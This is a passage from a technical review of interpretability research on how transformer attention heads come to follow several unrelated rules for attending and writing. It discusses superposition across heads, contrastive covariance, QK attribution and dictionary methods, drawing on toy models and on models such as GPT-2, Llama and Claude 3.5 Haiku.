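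A head with 64 dimensions has far more room for overlapping rules than one with two. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) gives a construction in which every item has its own dimension in the stream and should attend to one other item. Each target has a random key of 64 entries, each +1 or −1, and the item that should attend to it has the same entries in its query. Before any division, a correct match scores 64, while a wrong one typically scores about 8 above or below zero. The number of dimensions needed to separate correct matches from wrong ones grows only logarithmically with the number of items. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head can also distinguish more conditions than its rank if it recognises them through combinations of singular vectors.

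Real models don't have a separate dimension in the stream for every item, and this makes interference worse. For $m$ items in a stream of $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions, Adler shows that the total key dimension across all heads needs to grow roughly as

$$\frac{m\log m}{d_{\text{model}}}$$

in a simplified model where only the strongest head counts for each pair. The construction for ordinary softmax needs another logarithmic factor, because the correct source has to outweigh many wrong ones. Interference grows with the number of relations in each head, so dividing the same total dimension among more heads can store more relations. Experiments with one-layer models, including one that used GPT-2's token vectors, showed sharp improvements near the predicted sizes.

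These results describe how much a head could hold, not what trained language models put in it. Adler counts relations between individual items, and a single general rule can cover thousands of them. When Franco and colleagues trained a toy head on more feature pairs than it had dimensions, the least important pairs shared a direction, while most singular vectors still lined up with features. If language models behave the same way, a head's strongest rule might look separate from the others, with only the weaker ones mixed together.

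### An experiment with known reasons

Nobody knows in advance why a head in a trained language model should attend, so *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a purpose-built task in which the reason is known. The head receives 16 items, each with one of ten labels (the "payload"), and a selector that points to one of the items. It has to find that item and output its label.

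Each item has two hidden properties, $z_1$ and $z_2$. In one version of the task, these are lists of $r_1$ and $r_2$ signs (+1 or −1), and in another they are lists of continuous numbers. The selector has the same two properties as the correct item, but fixed random matrices place them along different directions in the input, so the head has to learn which query directions correspond to which key directions.

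To find the part of the QK circuit that handles $z_1$, Lee and colleagues compare two keys for each query. The key $k^+$ has the same $z_1$ as the query, while $k^-$ has a different one. Both have the same randomly chosen $z_2$, so its effect cancels when they subtract the averages:

$$\Delta C_{z_1}=\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\right]$$

This difference is the contrastive covariance. Its singular vectors give the directions in the queries and keys that respond to $z_1$. The researchers estimate how many dimensions $z_1$ uses by counting the singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

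The method recovered the correct numbers when $r_1+r_2$ was smaller than the head dimension, which was 8 or 16. Lee and colleagues then tested whether the directions mattered by swapping parts of the correct item's key with the same parts of another item's key. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less attention, although the difference shrank as the two properties filled more of the head.

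Because the researchers built the inputs, they could also calculate how every coordinate of the selector's properties interacts with every coordinate of an item's properties. If $B$ and $A$ are the matrices that place the properties in the selector and the items, and noise is left out, the score before scaling is

$$q^{\top}k=z_q^{\top}\,G\,z_k,\qquad G=B^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K A$$

When $r_1+r_2$ did not exceed the head dimension, the large entries of $G$ lay on its diagonal. Each coordinate of the selector matched only the same coordinate of an item, so the head had split each property into smaller, independent parts. When $r_1+r_2$ exceeded the head dimension, large entries appeared off the diagonal, so parts of $z_1$ interacted with parts of $z_2$. The heads still reached 99% accuracy in nearly all settings. The exception was the continuous version with eight dimensions, where accuracy fell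 to about 85%. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this compression possible, because the correct item only has to score higher than the others.

The mixing is superposition, but the head is not polysemantic, because it uses $z_1$ and $z_2$ together to follow a single rule, "find the item that matches the selector". In a task with $r_1=3$, for example, $z_1$ has eight possible values, so about two of the 15 wrong items share the selector's $z_1$ on average, and the head needs $z_2$ to rule them out. Both properties are also present in every item, so they can interfere every time. Unrelated rules that rarely apply together would interfere less often, and a head might start to mix them before it runs out of dimensions. The experiment therefore does not establish when a head will begin to mix unrelated rules.

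The same distinction matters for the results from language models. Lee and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, and describe the Llama results in most detail. They first looked at filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each used one dimension. Swapping the parts of the keys in these five dimensions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping five random dimensions. A match in any one category is enough reason for the head to attend, but the five reasons are related, since "attend to items of the requested category" covers them all.

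The second task was to remember which object was in which box. A prompt might place the jam in box Z, list eight other objects and their boxes, and end with a question about where the jam is. Nine heads in Llama attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They used two clues: the position of the pair in the list, which usually occupied two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object, which usually occupied nine or ten. Changing either clue moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. Normally both clues point to the same box, so they too serve one purpose.

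Lee and colleagues could also divide a head's score between the two clues and a remainder that neither explained. In one example, the object's identity contributed more than its position, though perhaps only because it used more dimensions. The division also showed each clue adding to the score of a wrong box, an error that the attention pattern could hide. If the two sets of directions overlap, the result depends on which clue the researchers remove first.

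The remainder could include other reasons for attending, related or not. In the filter heads, exchanging all five category dimensions did not move all the attention, so other features must have contributed. Contrastive covariance can identify these features only if a researcher already has a guess about what they are, because the researcher has to choose what differs between $k^+$ and $k^-$.

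## How a head comes to write several kinds of information

Once a head attends to a source, it multiplies the vector there by the same matrix $W_{OV}$, whatever made it attend. Its output can still vary, because different parts of that vector can trigger different outputs. To see this, we can write the matrix as a sum of pairs:

$$W_{OV}=\sum_k \lambda_k\,d_k\,c_k^{\top}$$

Each pair reads how strongly the feature $c_k$ is present at the source and writes that amount, multiplied by a strength $\lambda_k$, along the direction $d_k$. The pairs in the sum need not be related. For example, the toy head's mixed OV circuit has two pairs, one for dates and one for brackets.

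The singular value decomposition is one way to find such pairs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that links images with text. *Beyond Components* uses singular vectors in a similar way and reports separate directions in head 9.6 for semantic separation, entity salience and sequence initialisation.

However, the singular vectors need not be the pairs that the model learned. The two pairs in the toy circuit are equally strong, which allows a second decomposition:

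$$d_1c_1^{\top}+d_2c_2^{\top}=\tfrac12(d_1+d_2)(c_1+c_2)^{\top}+\tfrac12(d_1-d_2)(c_1-c_2)^{\top}$$

Both sides are valid singular value decompositions of the same matrix, but each term on the right mixes dates with brackets. The decomposition also returns at most 64 pairs for a head in GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this limit by allowing more pairs than the matrix has rows or columns, and choose pairs by their effect on the model's output.

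### Different sources, or one source with several features

A head can write different things because it reads different sources. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes a set of heads that produce words such as "NBA" when a basketball feature is active, baseball words for a baseball feature, and tennis words for a tennis feature. The description "write words associated with this sport" covers all of these outputs, so these examples do not make the heads polysemantic.

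A single source can also trigger several outputs. In "(July 1776", the "1" follows a month and is inside a bracket, so the toy head writes information about both. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. One could describe this mixture as grammatical agreement, or as three kinds of information that the head copies together.

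In either case, the head cannot write information about one of the features it reads at a source without writing the others too. Attending less to the "1" would weaken the date and bracket information equally. If only the date matters at the destination, later layers have to ignore the bracket information.

A head also loses some information when it divides its attention. If it gives half its attention to a source with only the date feature and half to a source with only the bracket feature, it writes $\tfrac12 d_1+\tfrac12 d_2$. It would write the same thing if it gave half its attention to one source with both features and the rest to a source with neither. Later layers can recover from this output that both features were present, but not whether they came from the same source.

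### Crowding among the outputs

Later layers can separate a head's outputs perfectly if the outputs lie at right angles. Suppose a head has six outputs but only two dimensions to write in, with the output directions evenly spaced 60 degrees apart. When the head writes one output at strength 1, a later layer reading along either neighbouring direction receives $\cos 60°=0.5$. It receives −0.5 along the next two directions and −1 along the opposite one.

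With the same six directions in the QK circuit, a neighbouring key had half the correct score but received only about 2% of the attention, because softmax exaggerates differences between scores. A head does not apply softmax to what it writes, so the leak stays at half strength. Larger weights do not help, since they scale the correct signal and the leak equally.

Other parts of the model can sometimes remove the leak. A later neuron could subtract 0.5 from its input and set negative results to zero, which would leave only the correct signal. If the six directions instead raised the scores of six tokens directly, the softmax that produces the model's prediction would reduce the leak's effect. With a score of 8 for the correct token and 4 for each neighbour, the correct token would receive about 96% of the probability among the six.

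Both remedies depend on the head writing one output at a time. With directions spaced 60 degrees apart, the two neighbours of $d_1$ add up to exactly $d_1$. If the head writes both neighbours at full strength, its output is the same as if it had written $d_1$, and later layers cannot distinguish the two cases from that output alone. Separate directions therefore matter more for outputs that one source often triggers together than for outputs that come from different sources in different texts.

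A head with 64 dimensions has more room, because two random directions in it typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{64}=0.125$. One unwanted output therefore leaks at about an eighth of its strength. If sixteen unwanted outputs are active at once, their leaks partly cancel but still typically add up to about half the strength of a single output.

Outputs from different heads can also interfere, because every layer writes into the same residual stream. The twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 small could each write to a separate 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, but the model has 144 heads, and its neurons write to the stream too. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by reading information and writing its negative, which cancels it.

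Overlap on the reading side adds to the problem. For two pairs of strength 1,

$$d_1^{\top}W_{OV}\,c_1=1+(d_1\cdot d_2)(c_1\cdot c_2),\qquad d_1^{\top}W_{OV}\,c_2=(d_1\cdot d_2)+(c_1\cdot c_2)$$

The first expression is the connection the head needs, from $c_1$ to $d_1$. The second is an unwanted connection from $c_2$ to $d_1$. If both overlaps are 0.125, the needed connection changes by less than 2%, but the unwanted one has a strength of 0.25. The product in the first expression is the measure of interference between weights that Chris Olah proposed in Anthropic's May 2023 update.

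*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) calls unwanted connections of this kind interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two copies of a small network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated between copies. In a more complex network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate the two kinds.

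These networks had no attention heads, but the same algebra applies to an OV circuit. If researchers use the weights to list everything a head could write, some entries will be interference. Counting those entries as extra kinds of information would make the head look more polysemantic than it is.

### Why the output cannot depend on the destination

A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes the crossed phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and giving the head more dimensions would not prevent this.

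Let $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{at}}$ be the attention that each preposition pays to "keep". Let $m$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the head raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" when it attends fully to "keep". Its effects are then:

| Current token | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | $\alpha_{\text{in}}\,m$ | $\alpha_{\text{in}}\,b$ |
| "at" | $\alpha_{\text{at}}\,m$ | $\alpha_{\text{at}}\,b$ |

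Attention weights cannot be negative, so the two correct phrases gain only if $m$ and $b$ are both positive, which makes all four entries positive. Changing how much "in" attends to "keep" scales the whole row, so it can't favour "mind" over "bay". If both prepositions give "keep" 0.9 of their attention and $m=b=2$, every entry is 1.8.

Adding earlier layers would not remove this limit. They could add information about the preceding text to the vector at "keep", but they couldn't indicate there whether "in" or "at" will follow, because no position can read from a later one.

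The rest of the model can make up for the error. The current token also affects the prediction directly through the residual stream. Suppose that "in" adds 3 to the score of "mind" this way, and "at" adds 3 to the score of "bay". The correct phrases then total 4.8 and the crossed ones 1.8, which makes the correct word $e^3\approx 20$ times as likely as the wrong one. The head raises the scores of words that go with "keep", and the preposition determines which of them scores higher. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much such errors harm a model's predictions, and they expected other effects to partly mask the errors in larger models.

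### Toy models that use several heads

Researchers at Anthropic then studied what a model does when the direct effect of the current token is not enough. They used skip-trigrams, rules of the form [A] … [B] → [C], where C should follow B if A appeared earlier. A set of skip-trigrams is OV-incoherent if several destination tokens must attend to the same source token but need different outputs.

In Anthropic's May 2023 update, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one across at least two heads. The researchers described this as superposition across attention heads.

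*Gated Attention Blocks* illustrates how two heads could store three skip-trigrams. Suppose that an earlier A means that X should follow B, Y should follow C and Z should follow D. One head attends to A from B and D, and the other attends to A from C and D. With made-up numbers, their effects on the scores could be:

| Current token | Heads attending to A | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | First | 3 | −3 | 2 |
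| C | Second | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | Both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At D, the two heads' effects on X and Y cancel, while their effects on Z add up. Someone who examined only the first head would conclude that it predicts X at D, although the two heads together predict Z.

The same project trained a four-head model on five skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram counted as stored in one head if the model still predicted the right token when any combination of the other heads was switched off. Four of the five passed this test, and the fifth depended on all four heads. The trained heads did not always attend fully to the shared source, so they did not exactly follow the scheme in the table.

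These results seemed to show that models turn to superposition when they run out of heads. But in Anthropic's update of July 2023, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah showed that two heads can handle a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams without error. Suppose that 4 should follow 1, and 5 should follow 2, but only if 0 appeared earlier:

- The first head always attends to the current token. It predicts 4 at 1 and 5 at 2, as if 0 had appeared.
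- The second head attends to 0 if it is present and then writes nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction.

This works because both heads can read the current token at its own position, where an OV circuit has access to the destination. The second head also relies on differences in attention scores to prioritize some sources over others. The original researchers had assumed that each skip-trigram needed its own head, so they misjudged how many heads the task required. They were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description. In trained models, each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams rather than following this division.

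Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) studied what they called OV-coherent superposition, in which the destination stays the same but the correct output depends on two source tokens. Each sequence contained two tokens from a set of four, possibly the same token twice, and each of the ten possible pairs had its own output. Two heads learned opposite orders of priority for attending to these tokens. If the sequence contained 3 and 4, one head attended to 3 and promoted the outputs for pairs containing 3, while the other attended to 4 and promoted the outputs for pairs containing 4. The output for (3, 4) was the only one that both heads promoted.

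A head in this model can also use the absence of a token. If it attends to its second-ranked token, its top-ranked token must be absent, so it need not promote any pair that contains the top-ranked one. This task did not require two heads, though. A single head with at least four dimensions could attend equally to both tokens and have each one promote the pairs that contain it, with slightly more support for the pair that contains it twice. The correct pair would then receive the most support. So finding two trained heads that share a task is not enough to show that the model had too few heads.

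Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built the shortage into a later experiment, described in Anthropic's update of January 2024. They created five behaviours, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The model received the five attention patterns ready-made and learned only how much of each behaviour to put into each head. If $m_i$ lists the two amounts for behaviour $i$, the combined output of the heads, before a final step that sets negative values to zero, is

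$$\sum_{i,j}(m_i\cdot m_j)\,O_{ij}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is what the OV circuit of behaviour $j$ would write using the attention pattern of behaviour $i$. The model needs the terms with $i=j$, and the others are crossed terms like "keep … in bay". Five vectors in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some crossed terms must remain if the model keeps all five behaviours. For example, if the vectors had length one and were spaced evenly around a circle, the crossed terms would have strengths of 0.31 and −0.81.

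The trained model arranged the five behaviours in a pattern that strongly resembled the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This happened when the OV circuits were sparse (most of their entries were zero) but tended not to happen when they were dense, probably because crossed terms from sparse circuits affect fewer outputs and so do less damage. Of these toy models, this one gives the clearest evidence for superposition across heads. However, its attention patterns came from a fixed procedure rather than from queries and keys, so it does not show that ordinary training would produce the same arrangement.

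### Heads shared among independent factors

Experiments with the artificial sequences governed by independent factors show that a head can also serve several purposes when there is plenty of room to keep them apart. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) created such sequences by combining the outputs of five factors into a single token at each step. There were 432 possible tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that each had five parts.

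To predict the next token, the model must track what the text so far implies about each factor. Tracking all combinations together would take 242 dimensions, but tracking the factors separately takes only ten. During training, the activations in a four-layer model shrank to about ten dimensions, with an orthogonal subspace for each factor, even though the residual stream had 120. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

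Attention heads need not each handle a separate factor, since only the sum of what they write for each factor matters. According to *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a head may specialise in one factor, share a factor with other heads, or contribute to several factors at once.

A simplified example shows how sharing can arise. Suppose that two heads each attend to the current position and the one before, and that each head's OV circuit multiplies a factor's information by a fixed number. For factor 1, the multipliers are 1 in the first head and 0.5 in the second. For factor 2, they are 1 and −0.5:

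| | Current position | Previous position |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of first head | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attention of second head | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Combined weight for factor 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Combined weight for factor 2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Both heads contribute to both factors, and neither attention pattern matches what happens to either factor. The last two rows do describe the computation. To obtain this kind of description, the study introduces a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into one factor's subspace. In the simplified example, the measure for factor $n$ and source position $s$ would be

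$$E_n(s)=\sum_h A^h_s\,w^h_n$$

where $A^h_s$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to $s$ and $w^h_n$ is its multiplier for factor $n$. Many combinations of heads give the same $E_n$. For instance, one head could attend only to the current position and the other only to the previous one, with multipliers of 0.9 and 0.6 for factor 1 and of 0.7 and −0.2 for factor 2.

According to the study, whether heads specialise depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generates the data. The spectrum is the set of the process's eigenvalues, which determine how quickly the influence of older tokens fades and whether it changes sign. In the example, a single head could handle factor 1 by attending to the two positions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and multiplying the result by 1.5. No single head could handle factor 2, because that factor needs a positive weight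 at one position and a negative weight at the other, and attention weights are never negative.

With three heads, one could specialise in factor 1 while the other two work together on factor 2, but if there are only two heads, at least one must serve both factors. Even when there are enough heads to specialise, a shared arrangement that makes the same predictions has the same loss, so the starting weights and the path of training can determine which arrangement the model learns. Jermyn and colleagues also found evidence that behaviours are spread across heads in a trained language model, but nobody has a list of the true factors for ordinary text.

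## How to detect several reasons for attending

In the toy models, researchers chose the rules first and then looked at how the heads stored them. With a trained language model, they have to work backwards from what a head does to why it does it. Attention patterns are the easiest thing to record, so the crudest method is to collect them from ordinary text and sort them.

### Sorting attention patterns

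One group of researchers tried this on head 1.4 of a four-layer attention-only model. In earlier work, the head had attended roughly to the previous token in some parts of a prompt and acted as an induction head in others. To see how it behaves more generally, they ran the model on 5,000 samples of web text and code from its training data. This gave about five million rows of attention weights, one for each destination position. They assigned a row to a simple behaviour, such as attending to the last few tokens, if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. They labelled all other rows unknown.

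The head's most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens. The second most common was inactivity, in which it attended only to the markers at the start or end of a text, and unknown rows came third. At some line breaks followed by indentation, about 87% of rows were unknown. The researchers believed most of these followed a rule missing from their list, in which the head attends from one indented line break to another with a larger indentation. The size of the unknown group is a poor guide to how many reasons a head has for attending, because it depends on which rules researchers think of in advance.

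A head can also attend somewhere without moving any useful information. To check for this, the researchers wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At one position at a time, they replaced the head's attention with attention to the first token only. The table gives the results for the position where each behaviour should matter:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct predictions | Mean probability of the correct token |
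|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions made little difference. The model therefore relies on this head in all three situations, and studying only one of them would have led to too narrow a label.

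The experiment does not prove that the head has three unrelated reasons for attending. Tokens that look different to a reader may share a feature that the head matches, and the researchers could not work out how the query and key weights produce the patterns. The tasks also overlap, because the destination in both the induction example and the indentation task is an indented line break. The researchers did not examine the OV circuit, so the results do not show whether the head writes one kind of information or several.

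### Comparing queries and keys

The next step is to look at the vectors that produce the attention pattern. Luger and colleagues did this for the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that follows the year and newline rules. Earlier research had picked out this head for its newline rule alone. The head uses that rule to compute line length, with help from character-counting heads in the previous layer. The year rule and the attention between pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret", showed up only on ordinary text. Together, the three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers examined.

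They then collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They labelled the points using simple rules about tokens, such as counting a pair as a year if a three-digit number attended to a "1" immediately before it. PCA did not use these labels, but the three behaviours still formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

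This is better evidence than the attention patterns alone. If the head had merged its rules, as in the matrix $8\,(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)^{\top}$, "776" and a newline would produce the same query and land on the same point in the plot.

However, Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses rather than test them, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. Consider a head with two dimensions whose query is always (8, 0). Keys of (1, 5) and (1, −5) would form two distant clusters, but both would score 8, so the head would attend to them equally. PCA could also miss two reasons that differ only along directions with little variation, because the first few components would show a single cloud. The researchers found a single cloud for another head, which they call the answer selection head, and could not tell from it whether that head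 had one behaviour or several.

There is a second piece of evidence for the year rule. When features were passed through the head's query and key weights, the ones that ended up closest to a year feature were all about years, so the head does not seem to merge this rule with the other two. Together with the clusters and the token patterns, this is good evidence that the head has several unrelated reasons for attending.

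None of this evidence showed that the year rule stops at 1986. Even the features that matched in individual examples, "1" at the source and the particular three digits at the destination, were consistent with a rule covering every year up to 1999. The researchers do not explain the cut-off.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To find out which features make a head attend, Kamath and colleagues use the split of the score into pairs of features, which they call QK attribution. The full version has more terms than the earlier formula, because a sparse autoencoder does not reproduce the residual stream perfectly. Its description of a position has three parts: the active features, a constant bias and an error:

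$$x_{\text{dest}}=\sum_i a_i f_i+b_{\text{dec}}+\varepsilon_{\text{dest}},\qquad x_{\text{src}}=\sum_j b_j f_j+b_{\text{dec}}+\varepsilon_{\text{src}}$$

Putting both into the formula for the score, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, gives

$$\begin{aligned}x_{\text{dest}}^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_{\text{src}}=\;&\sum_{i,j}a_i b_j\,f_i^{\top}W_{QK}f_j+\sum_j b_j\,b_{\text{dec}}^{\top}W_{QK}f_j\\&+\sum_i a_i\,f_i^{\top}W_{QK}b_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}^{\top}W_{QK}b_{\text{dec}}+E\end{aligned}$$

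where $E$ collects every product that involves an error.

The first sum contains the pairs from the earlier formula. The second makes the head favor certain sources, whatever the destination. For instance, in the heads that complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", the query-side bias interacts with general features for names, so these heads seem to favor names at all times.

The next two terms are the same for every source, so they do not affect the attention pattern, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. For the same reason, a negative score does not necessarily mean that a head avoids a source. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that the scores between features in Llama-3.1-8B are negative on average in almost every layer, although its heads still have to attend somewhere. The last term, $E$, is the part of the score that the method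 cannot explain.

QK attribution doesn't require researchers to guess a head's reasons for attending in advance, unlike the contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues. Researchers choose a destination and a source, compute every term, and list the largest ones. They still have to work out how the terms combine.

On the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt, the largest terms include the match between "Mary" and "token after 'Mary'" and the match on the name of an aunt or uncle. Both raise the score of "Sue", but the list does not show whether they are alternative or joint reasons. That depends on the other positions, and the earlier "Mary" is probably also marked as an aunt's name. The table below uses made-up strengths and three possible sources: "Sue", the earlier "Mary", and a first token that always scores 6. It gives the share of attention that "Sue" receives:

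| Matches that remain | Each match adds 4 | Each match adds 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Only "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'" | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Only the name of an aunt or uncle | 0.11 | 0.47 |

If each match adds 4, the head attends to "Sue" only when both are present. If each adds 8, the "Mary" match is enough alone, but the aunt-or-uncle match is not, because it raises the score of the earlier "Mary" as much as that of "Sue". QK attribution would give the two matches equal credit in either case.

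Removing each match separately from the input to the QK circuits would tell these cases apart. Either way, the two matches serve one purpose.

### When different matches follow one rule

A long list of matches can also come from a single rule. In Chris Olah's notes for Anthropic, an induction head may match the current token and also match the token before it with the token two places before the source. QK attribution would list these matches as separate terms, and other words would produce other terms, but all of them are part of induction.

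Luger and colleagues describe a less obvious example, in which a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The word "gleam" had not appeared before, so a search for repeated tokens would not have identified this as induction. QK attribution showed that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was performing induction on sounds instead of tokens.

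The heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to check statements are harder to classify. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the color of a banana is yellow. One group, the concordance heads, attended from the color to "banana" when the two agreed, and another, the discordance heads, did so when they disagreed. In the concordance heads, the match between "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score and the match between "red" and "banana" lowered it, while the discordance heads showed the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both groups, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

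The same heads also responded to arithmetic. In "18+5=23", a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 matched the "5". The rule "attend if the two things agree" covers both sums and the colors of fruit, though a list of matches would suggest two unrelated reasons for attending. The weights offer some support for this rule, since the interactions between features are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out which properties these heads can check. If the heads work for many properties beyond those used to come up with the rule, one general rule is the better account.

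### Position

QK attribution is harder to apply when a model encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. The residual stream does not contain this information, so a list of features cannot show its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues include the rotation explicitly. They split the query and key weights into simple components, each of which reads one direction in the stream and adds one vector to the query or key. A pair of components then contributes

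$$(r_c\cdot x_{\text{dest}})\,\left(q_c^{\top}R_\tau\,k_{c'}\right)\,(r'_{c'}\cdot x_{\text{src}})$$

to the score before scaling. Here $r_c$ and $r'_{c'}$ are the directions that the two components read, $q_c$ and $k_{c'}$ are the vectors they add, and $R_\tau$ is the rotation for two positions that are $\tau$ tokens apart.

They used this formula to study head 1.1 of a small language model. By the usual test it is a previous-token head, but on average it gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Much of that attention comes from a query component that matters on 96.7% of tokens and a key component that matters on 99.8%. The rotation makes this pair add a lot at short distances and little or nothing at longer ones, so the head attends to recent tokens whatever they are. Without the rotation, a pair that is almost always present would add nearly the same amount to every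 source, and softmax would cancel it.

The same query component also interacts with a second key component, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common linking words. This interaction matters on fewer tokens and is strongest at longer distances. The head therefore has at least two reasons for attending, one based on distance alone and one based on both distance and content.

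Deleting the shared query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while deleting any other query component had no visible effect. This result confirms that the shared component matters, but deleting it cannot separate the two reasons for attending, because both use it. Removing a single pair from the sum is more precise. When the researchers removed only the pair that favours recent tokens, attention to those tokens disappeared, so the distance rule depends on that pair.

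### A rule that appeared in made-up sentences

QK attribution also does not deal with competition between sources. Researchers can compute every source's terms, including the negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the negative terms that matter.

Luger and colleagues encountered this problem with a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that often attends between places, people and sports teams. Its behavior on ordinary text was confusing. In one example, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing basketball for the Nets. In another, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

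The basketball example suggested that the head might avoid things that belong together, so the researchers wrote sentences to test this. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. In the 185 sentences about cities, the country's name nearly always attended most to the foreign city, which confirmed the idea on a larger scale. The head's weights produce this effect. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17, but the query and key weights make the similarity negative. The researchers call the behavior same-set suppression.

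This rule helped explain the strange attention to "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. Replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, reduced the attention to 0.10.

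The rule is incomplete even for this example. When the researchers tried the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but much lower than for Ivory Coast. QK attribution also showed that the match between Ivory Coast and Zambia raised the score, so the head does more than suppress places that belong together.

On ordinary text, some of the head's examples did not involve places, and others linked places in the same region without an odd one out. These could be signs that the head is polysemantic, with unrelated reasons for attending. But *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a head may also look uninterpretable because it does only part of a job shared among several heads, or because researchers have divided up the computation in the wrong way. The made-up sentences establish one regularity in how this head attends, but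 they cannot show how many other reasons it has.

### Learning a list of reasons

Researchers can try to list every match that makes a head attend, rather than studying one example at a time. The simplest way is to calculate $f_i^{\top}W_{QK}f_j$ for every pair of features, which requires no text. Liu and Deng did this for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and picked out those that should strongly affect attention in at least one head. They then deleted each of these features on prompts where it was active. Deleting features chosen for their effect on queries typically changed attention in the predicted head at least 43 times as much as deleting comparable features. For features chosen for their effect on keys, the ratio was at least 9.

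The weights can therefore identify features that direct attention. But a list based only on weights can include pairs of features that never occur in the same text, and a strong connection between those features never affects where the head attends. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) notes that a model might even place such features close together to save space, because they would not interfere in practice.

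The project avoided this problem by learning the list from text. For each of three layers in GPT-2 small, it trained one dictionary of features for queries and another for keys to reproduce the layer's attention patterns. A second round of training removed pairs of features that the reconstruction didn't need. Of about 69 million possible combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head, only 25,000 to 51,000 remained, and the reconstructed patterns were still highly accurate.

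In head 10.0, which is known for copying names, several query features matched the same key feature for names. One was active on prepositions and conjunctions, and another on titles that a name should follow. The project describes these as distinct reasons for attending to names, though they are related, since both help the head find a name to copy. Other pairs in the same layer linked months to numbers that might be days, or involved prompts to follow or subscribe to something online. Finding that pairs this different all mattered to one head would be good evidence of QK polysemanticity, but many of the learned features and pairs were hard to interpret, and the project did not work out a complete list of pairs for any single head.

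Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter version called QK diagonalization. It also learns features for queries and keys, but each query feature may interact with only one key feature:

$$\text{score}(\text{dest},\text{src})\approx\sum_i g_i(q_{\text{dest}})\,h_i(k_{\text{src}})$$

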